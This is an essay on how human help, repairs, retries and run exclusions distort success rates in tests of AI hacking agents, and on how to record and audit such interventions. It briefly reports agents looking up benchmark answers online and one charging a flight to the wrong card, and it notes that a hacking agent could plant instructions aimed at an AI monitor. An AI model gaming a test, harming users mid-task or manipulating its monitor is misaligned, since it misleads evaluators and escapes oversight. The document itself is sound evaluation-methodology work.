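Testers who repair a target and then count the success might defend it like this:

1. The fault belonged to the test environment, not to the task or the agent.
2. The repair restored the intended conditions and did nothing else.
3. Neither the repair nor anything the operator said gave the agent information about the solution.
4. The agent did all the hacking, before and after the repair.
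5. Therefore the success is the agent's.

The argument is persuasive when a power cut takes down the laboratory, but weaker when the cause is less clear. An agent's own exploit may have crashed the server, for example. In *InfraBench*, an agent scores zero if it leaves its environment so broken that the grading program can't run. Coping with faults may also be part of the skill under test, since an agent that can't recover from a dropped connection isn't ready to work unattended, even if the tester's network caused the fault.

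Repairs can also do more than restore the intended conditions. Suppose an agent guesses so many passwords that the target locks the account, and the target then crashes for an unrelated reason. Rebooting the target might clear the lock and undo the agent's mistake. An operator who explains the repair to the agent can also easily violate the third premise.

"The success is the agent's" could mean that the agent supplied all the hacking skill, or that it would have succeeded with nobody there. The four premises, if all are true, establish only the first, because the run might have ended without the repair. The argument therefore supports counting the run towards a ceiling on the success rate, but not towards the rate of success without help.

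A success rate also depends on the runs that the operator chose not to repair. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs when the network works. In a test of 20 runs, the network drops in 10. The operator reads the transcripts, reconnects the five agents that seem closest to finishing and excludes the other five. Four of the reconnected agents succeed, along with five of the ten that never lost the network. The score is 9 out of 15, or 60%, although the operator gave no hints and every repair was legitimate.

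To support a success rate, the argument must also assume that the operator would have made the same repair however the run was going. Testers who credit the agent with a success after a repair must also count a failure after a repair, rather than blame it on the crash.

### Attackers restart and repair too

A strict ban on human help during a test can make an agent look safer than it is, because criminals using it can restart a crashed harness, reconnect a network or try again the next day. Kapoor and colleagues similarly argue that the eight hours of setup for their App Store experiment are a real burden for one honest developer, but a spammer would do that work once and reuse it for every later submission.

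Repeated attempts also help an attacker more than a low success rate suggests. If an agent has a 2% chance of breaking into a particular system on each independent attempt, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A report that gave only the 2% could badly mislead readers. Legitimate penetration testers benefit from repetition too, which is why Conde and colleagues pool findings across runs.

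This is a strong case for testing agents with help, but the report should still disclose that help so readers know what kind of attacker the test represents. Kahan and colleagues count rescue medicine as part of a treatment only if doctors also use it in ordinary practice. By that standard, a test of real-world risk should include reconnecting the attacker's own network. It shouldn't include hints from someone who has read the solution, or restoring the victim's server from a clean copy, because an attacker can't do that.

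Even when computing power is cheap enough for many attempts on a real target, failed logins can lock accounts and set off alarms, so the hundredth attempt may have much worse odds than the first. Needing human help also limits how many targets one attacker can handle, while an agent that needs no help doesn't have this limit. If each run needs 15 minutes of a person's time, one person can support 32 runs in an eight-hour day.

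A test of risk should therefore report the agent's success rate both without help and with realistic human help. A large gap would suggest that the agent benefits skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, while a small gap may mean that the attacker's skill hardly matters.

### Comparisons between models and over time

Unreported help is especially misleading when readers compare scores. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 agents four attempts at each of 250 tasks. The tasks are defensive (agents find and fix software vulnerabilities), but retries should have a similar effect in attacks.

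| Model | Average success on one attempt | Solved at least once in four attempts | Solved in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 132 tasks (53%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 138 tasks (55%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | Not stated |

GPT-6 Astra beats DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 6.6 points when each model gets one attempt per task, but falls slightly behind when each gets four. GPT-6 Astra has less to gain from retries because its results are more consistent. It had both successes and failures on only 44 tasks, against 92 for DeepSeek. If an operator restarted only DeepSeek, up to three times per task, and didn't report it, DeepSeek would appear to lead by more than nine points. GPT-6 Astra also solved more tasks on all four attempts than any other model, including Claude Opus 5.5, which leads on both the one-attempt and four-attempt success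 rates.

Giving every model the same help can still distort the differences between their unaided success rates, even when the ranking stays correct. With two restarts per task, the gap between agents that succeed 50% and 90% of the time shrinks from 40 points to about 12, but the gap between agents that succeed 5% and 20% of the time grows from 15 points to about 35.

Excluding runs can make it unclear which of two models is better. Suppose one model succeeds in 12 of 20 runs, a score of 60% with no exclusions. A second model succeeds in 9 of 20, but the tester excludes 6 runs and reports 9/14, or 64%. If those 6 runs had been completed, the second model's rate could have been anywhere from 45% to 75%, so either model might be better.

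Unreported help can also hide progress between models. Suppose an older model passes each of four hard points with probability 0.7 and a newer one with probability 0.9. Without help, they succeed 24% and 66% of the time. If an operator helped the older model past one point it would have failed in each run and didn't report it, its published score would be 65%, and the newer model would seem to have barely improved.

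Unreported interventions can make progress look faster or slower than it is. Long tests on cyber ranges are expensive to repeat, so operators have more reason to rescue a failing run than they did with short puzzles. If they do this more often for newer models and don't report it, progress will look too fast. Newer harnesses also automate some of the work that operators used to do, which makes progress look too slow when new scores are compared with older, assisted ones. Readers can't tell which error is larger without knowing how much help each generation of agents received.

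## Recording and auditing interventions

Readers need a record of every intervention and a list of every run to work out how much the interventions changed a success rate. Kapoor and colleagues, who ran the App Store experiment, advise testers to help an agent past incidental obstacles but to write down exactly when, why and how they did it. They don't prescribe a format, but a useful one would let someone who wasn't there reclassify an intervention.

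### A record for each intervention

In this example, the network drops during the photo gallery run, and the agent mistakes the lack of response for a firewall. The operator restores the connection and records the intervention in ten fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | gallery-07 |
| Time | 1:22:10 to 1:26:05 after the start |
| Person | Operator B, who has read the solution |
| Trigger | No reply from the target for two minutes, when rule 4 calls for a repair |
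| Exact text or command | `ip link set lab0 down`, `ip link set lab0 up`, then a message to the agent: "The connection had dropped. It is working again." |
| Part changed | The lab network and the agent's conversation |
| State before | Link down, web server running, agent's script on the disk |
| State after | Link up, web server running, script still there, agent's live session lost |
| Kind | Repair, possibly steering |
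| Did the agent ask? | No |

The most important thing to record is the exact text of any message the operator sends to the agent. For example, an operator might reconnect the network and tell the agent that no firewall is blocking it, but log only "reconnected the network". Whether that message counts as steering is debatable, and a second person needs its wording to judge. The operator's own label for the intervention should therefore be provisional.

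The trigger shows whether the operator followed a rule that would apply to any run, such as "no reply for two minutes", or reacted to the agent's progress, as in "agent was close to root". The two state fields show side effects, such as a reboot that also unlocks an account.

The person field needs to record whether the person had read the solution, as well as their name, because someone who has read it can give a hint without meaning to. The field may also have to name a program, because "approved by operator B" would be misleading if a script approved the commands. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs its tests on a platform that lets a person watch a live run, approve commands, send messages or cancel the run. According to METR's *Babysitting Evals (ACP Control Channel)*, an AI agent can do all of this on the person's behalf, and METR supplies a sample script that approves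 every request.

### A list of every run

Intervention records can't reveal a run that somebody deleted. For that, testers need a list that gains an entry whenever a run starts, before anybody knows how it will end. This invented list covers one morning and afternoon:

| Run | Outcome | Interventions | Counted? | Reason for a restart or exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07 | Success | 1 repair | Yes | |
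| 08 | Lab network down for 40 minutes | None | No | Rule 6: outage longer than 30 minutes. Run 09 replaces it. |
| 09 | Failure at the time limit | None | Yes | |
| 10 | Provider refused the task | None | Yes, as a failure | |
| 11 | Operator ended the run after a stall | 1 stop | Yes, as a failure | |

The agent succeeded in one of the four counted runs (25%), or one of the five started (20%). A reader who prefers to exclude refusals can recalculate the rate as one in three. The list should also give each run's start and end times, model, harness version, limits and starting snapshot of the target. For each excluded run, it should record who made the decision and whether that person had seen the transcript.

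When runs are numbered consecutively, a deleted run leaves a visible gap in the list, such as a jump from 08 to 10. The harness should assign the numbers, since people may not bother to number a run that crashes in its first minute.

### Rules before the first run

The testers should write rule 4 and rule 6 before run 01, while they can't know which results a threshold would remove. The rules should cover:

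- which faults allow a repair, how long the operator waits, and what the operator may tell the agent
- when to restart, resume or exclude a run
- how to count refusals and exhausted budgets
- how many runs to make, and when to stop early

Stopping early is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and a tester plans two runs but stops after the first if it succeeds. Half of such tests end at once with a reported rate of 100%. A quarter end with one success in two runs, and a quarter with none. The average reported rate is

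0.5 × 100% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.25 × 0% = 62.5%

although nobody has helped the agent or hidden a run. Modern software makes this kind of stopping convenient. UK AISI's *Control Channel* describes commands in Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, that calculate interim scores while a test is still going, and a "drain" command that lets current runs finish but starts no more. It suggests draining a test when "you've seen enough". That is sensible for saving money, but a tester who has just looked at the interim score should say so.

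The team can show that it wrote the intervention rules before the test by giving a dated copy to someone outside the team. It can still change the rules later, since a long test will probably produce a fault that nobody foresaw. If it does change them, it should date and explain the change and report the results under both versions.

### What dry runs are for

Before the App Store experiment, Kapoor and colleagues held two dry runs, which are rehearsals that don't count towards the results. The dry runs exposed several problems, which the team fixed before the main run. Both were stopped before submitting an app, to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers.

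A dry run of a hacking test should confirm that the target starts, that the prompt permits the intended route, and that someone can reach the flag. It should also test the record-keeping. An operator can disconnect the network on purpose, repair it, and check that the record contains everything a reader would need.

Dry runs can bias a test in two ways. If the team rehearses on a target that it later uses in scored runs, it may build hints about that target into the harness. Rehearsing on a spare machine of similar difficulty avoids this. The team could also relabel a disappointing real run as a rehearsal, so it should mark each dry run in the run list before the run starts.

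### What Inspect records

Inspect already captures much of this. A run here corresponds to a "sample" in Inspect, which is one attempt at one task. UK AISI's *Agent Intervention* explains how an operator can join a live run, interrupt the agent and send it messages. UK AISI's *Log Files* and *inspect_ai.log* describe what testers can change afterwards.

| Human act | What the log keeps | What may be missing |
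|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | The text, with the operator marked as its source | Who sent it and why |
| Interrupting the agent | An interrupt event | Who did it and why |
| Ending a run | A limit event, with the operator as its type | Who did it and why |
| Changing a time or token limit | Old and new values, author, time | The reason, which is optional |
| Retrying after an error | The earlier errors | Old log files, if automatic clean-up is on |
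| Invalidating a run | Author, time | The reason, which is optional |
| Reversing an invalidation | The run counts as valid again | The command takes no author or reason |
| Editing a score | Every earlier value, author, time | The reason, which is optional |

Answers to the agent's questions are easier to trace than unprompted help. An agent with Inspect's "ask user" tool can send a person a form, and the answer goes back to the model as the tool's result, so the log records that the agent asked.

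Operator messages are the hardest part to audit, because the documentation describes no field for the sender or the reason. The connection doesn't necessarily identify the sender either. UK AISI warns that the server has no authentication of its own, so anyone who can reach its network port can direct the agent. For changes to limits, Inspect by default takes the author's name from the code-management tool Git or from the computer account, so the author field won't distinguish operators who share an account.

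A cancelled command could also mislead a reader of the transcript. If a command hangs, the operator can cancel it without ending the run, and the model receives the same message as after an ordinary timeout. This is a good way to avoid giving the model a hint. The documentation says that the transcript records every intervention, but it describes specific log entries only for messages, interrupts and cancelled runs. A team that relies on this feature should test it in a dry run to see whether the log attributes the timeout to a person.

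Inspect lets an operator "requeue" a run that crashed or that someone cancelled, but not one that finished normally. An operator therefore can't use the command to replace a failure after the run finishes, but can cancel a run when the agent is struggling and then requeue it. According to UK AISI, the final log and totals reflect the new attempt, with the earlier errors attached as history. Someone who reads only the totals would miss the first attempt.

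Even automatic retries can distort results. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, Inspect scores only the final attempt when it retries a run after an error. If an agent's most aggressive attacks tend to crash the harness, retrying every crashed run will leave mostly cautious attempts in the results.

By default, Inspect also deletes some of the logs an auditor would want. When a tester retries a single evaluation, Inspect writes a new log file and keeps the old one. For a batch of evaluations, however, it cleans up the log files of failed runs, which UK AISI's *Eval Sets* lists as a feature. Since 6 October 2026, the clean-up has also removed older logs left by interrupted attempts, according to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026). Testers who plan to publish a success rate should use the `--no-retry-cleanup` option, described in UK AISI's *inspect eval-set*, which keeps the logs of failed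 attempts.

A transcript's reliability also depends on the version of Inspect that recorded it. An update on 25 October fixed a fault that let logged model inputs and outputs change when an agent later edited a message. Another update three days later stopped agents' commands from bypassing the transcript. Nothing suggests that these faults affected a published hacking result, but they are a reason to treat a transcript as strong but imperfect evidence of what happened. Inspect helps auditors judge that evidence by logging software package versions and whether the tester's code had uncommitted changes.

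### What a transcript can't show

A harness can record only what passes through it. If an operator reboots the target from another console, the transcript may show only a failed command followed by a successful one. The same is true when someone restores a virtual machine from its control panel, reconnects a cable or asks the university's security staff to unblock the agent.

Some changes come from outside the team. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that some providers replace a model without notice while keeping its name. Two runs that look identical in the records may therefore have used different models.

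A simple precaution is to give operators only one way to reach the target during a run, through a terminal that records every keystroke. The virtual-machine software and the network equipment usually keep their own logs, and testers should save these alongside the transcript. These records still won't capture conversations away from the terminal. If a colleague tells the operator "it's always the backup scripts" and the operator passes this on to the agent, the log will contain the hint but not its origin.

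### What reading transcripts in bulk has found

The leaderboard study also shows how much a success rate can leave out, even when every run is recorded. Its researchers collected 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, and used a language model to help read the transcripts from four of the benchmarks.

Some agents searched for the benchmark on the website Hugging Face and looked up the answer. Others charged a flight to the wrong credit card. One benchmark told agents not to guess, which led some models to withhold correct answers. The researchers also discovered, only after paying for many runs, that one customer-service agent had access to leaked data. They excluded that agent and explained why.

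These findings concern agents and software, not operators, and none of the nine benchmarks involves hacking. The method should still detect some interventions, because a model can search thousands of transcripts for operator messages or for a service that recovers without a command from the agent. It is less likely to recognise a neutral-sounding hint, because that requires knowing the solution. Kapoor and colleagues caution that a long run can produce hundreds of millions of tokens and that no single analysis is sure to catch everything.

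UK AISI notes that a hacking agent controls much of the text in its transcript, which could include instructions aimed at an AI monitor. A model that audits transcripts should therefore have no access to anything it could damage, and a person should check its conclusions.

### How to audit a test

Suppose a team reports ten runs of an agent, with six successes and two interventions. An auditor with access to the team's files could proceed as follows.

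An auditor can check for undisclosed runs by comparing the transcripts with the model provider's bill. The ten transcripts account for 38 million tokens, but the provider charged for 46 million. The average run used 3.8 million, so the extra 8 million could be two undisclosed runs. They could also come from dry runs or from a model that graded the answers. UK AISI says that Inspect logs the identifier of each request to several major providers, including retries, except when requests are sent in batches. The auditor can therefore ask the provider for the account's full list of requests and look for any that match no transcript. If the team runs the model on its own computers, the auditor can use the list of jobs on those computers instead of the bill.

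**2. The auditor compares the harness's run list with the report**, looking for missing run numbers, log files that don't appear in the results, and runs that the team renamed as rehearsals. Inspect also records how many samples the tester planned and how many finished, so the auditor can see if the tester abandoned the rest.

**3. Auditors can look for gaps in time.** For each run, Inspect stores the total time and the "working time", which excludes time spent waiting, for example on a rate limit, an approval or human input. If a run lasted 120 minutes with 98 minutes of working time, and its records explain 14 minutes of waiting, the auditor should ask about the other eight. However, an operator who reboots the target during a long scan leaves no gap.

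An auditor can trace each change of state to its cause. Suppose a web server fails at 0:45 and answers again at 0:55, with no command from the agent in between. Either the server restarted by itself or somebody restarted it, and the machine's system log will often show which. The auditor can also look for a locked account that opened or a file that no command created.

An auditor can compare snapshots of the target's disk from before and after the run, and try to match each difference to a command in the transcript. This works only if the team kept the target, and METR's platform has a setting that preserves it after the run. Exploits change many files in ways that are hard to predict, so a few unexplained differences are normal. The comparison also misses any change that somebody made and then undid.

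**6.** **The auditor should interview each operator separately** and have them describe the runs before they see the list of anomalies. "What did you do when the server went down in run 07?" is a better question than "Did you help the agent?", because operators may not think of a restart as help. The interviews should take place within days of the runs, because memory fades quickly.

**7. A second person should classify a sample of transcripts.** They should know the solution but not see the operator's labels, so that comparing the two sets of labels gives a fair measure of agreement.

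The size of that sample determines what the auditor can hope to find. In a larger test of 100 runs, suppose five contain unrecorded steering. If the auditor reads 20 transcripts at random, the chance of picking at least one of the five is

1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 68%

Reading 40 runs raises the chance of finding at least one assisted run to 93%. If 40 of the runs succeeded and all five assisted runs are among them, reading 20 of the successes gives a 98% chance. Concentrating on successes therefore makes sense when looking for hidden help, but suspicious exclusions are more likely to be among the failures and missing runs. All these figures assume that the reader recognises the steering.

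An unexplained anomaly may have a cause other than a hidden intervention. In the App Store experiment, the cost of the run fell from $35 to $3 an hour partway through. The transcript shows that the agent caused the drop unprompted, by handing routine checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes. Without the transcript, an auditor might have guessed that a person had changed the settings. The audit report should list the runs with anomalies that remain unexplained and give the success rate recalculated without them.

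### Logs that reveal tampering

An audit is of little use if the team being audited can rewrite the logs beforehand. Inspect stores its history of score edits, which UK AISI describes as an audit trail, in an ordinary file that anyone with write permission can alter or replace.

A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data gives a different fingerprint. Each log entry *e* gets a hash *h* that also depends on the entry before it:

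*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

If somebody deletes a hint from entry 50, the hash of that entry no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. The team could hide the deletion by recalculating every hash from that point on, so an outsider needs to hold a copy of the latest hash. Sending one to the auditor every hour would limit undetected changes to entries from the past hour.

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose logs of this kind for AI agents that defend company networks. They recommend keeping the evidence in a store that the agent can't rewrite and, for risky deployments, sending it there over a one-way connection that lets in data but no commands. These protections seem at least as useful in an offensive test, where the agent is trying to take over computers and might reach the one that holds the logs. Kang and colleagues applied the proposal to two imagined failures, but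 no one has tried it in a working security centre.

They also define "evidence completeness" as the share of required items that are available after an incident, and set a default pass mark of 95%. If this measure were applied to the ten-field record, an entry without a trigger would score 90% and fail. But the measure can't detect an intervention that nobody recorded, because the auditor doesn't know a record should exist.

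Hash chains have the same limitation. They can prove that an entry hasn't changed since a certain time, but not that it was true when the operator wrote it or that the operator recorded everything. If an operator reboots a server from another console and doesn't record it, the chain will still be intact. A team could also withhold the chain for an entire run. To prevent that, the harness would have to notify the outsider when each run starts.

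### Who could carry out an audit

Only the team that ran a test, or its company, can provide the transcripts, bills and operator interviews that an outside auditor needs. Kapoor and colleagues note that accounts of long, realistic evaluations often come only from the people who ran them, with little independent checking. They want AI companies to give outside evaluators early access to models and legal protection for safety tests that might otherwise break the terms of service.

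Neither measure would necessarily let an evaluator see the list of discarded hacking runs, so an agreement with an outside assessor should name the run list, the operator messages and the billing records. The company might insist on redacting confidential details, but it can black out an exploit without hiding that an operator restarted the run three times. Letting assessors publish the number of runs, exclusions and interventions in all cases would be a useful safeguard.

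### Whether to publish transcripts

Publishing logs lets anyone do part of the auditing. Kapoor and colleagues released the full logs of the App Store experiment so that others could check their claims and look for anything they had missed. They point out that this makes the analysis repeatable, though not the run itself. The leaderboard team also shared all its transcripts.

Hacking transcripts are more dangerous to share. A successful one may contain a working exploit, along with the failed attempts and corrections that would help somebody adapt it. A public transcript of a solved machine would also let later agents look up the answers, as some agents on the leaderboard did online.

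The danger of releasing a transcript depends on the target. For a practice machine with published walkthroughs, a transcript adds little that an attacker couldn't already find, so the case for releasing it is strong. For an unpatched flaw in a widely used browser, the team should wait at least until users have had time to install a fix. Private cyber ranges are in between, because their weaknesses may be artificial but a range loses its value once its solution is public.

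Redaction is a reasonable compromise, but it tends to remove evidence that the operator steered the agent. For example, "Try the overflow in the image parser" is both an attack detail and the clearest evidence of steering. The team can replace the message with a description such as "operator named the vulnerable component, 7 words". They can also publish a hash of the original, so that an assessor with private access can later confirm that it hasn't changed. The team should add random text before hashing, because otherwise an outsider could guess a short message and check the guess against the hash.

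Testers could remove attack details from the run list and the intervention records, then publish both with every result. This carries little risk, and readers can find answers to most of their questions in them. Testers could share the full transcripts only with assessors who agree to protect them.
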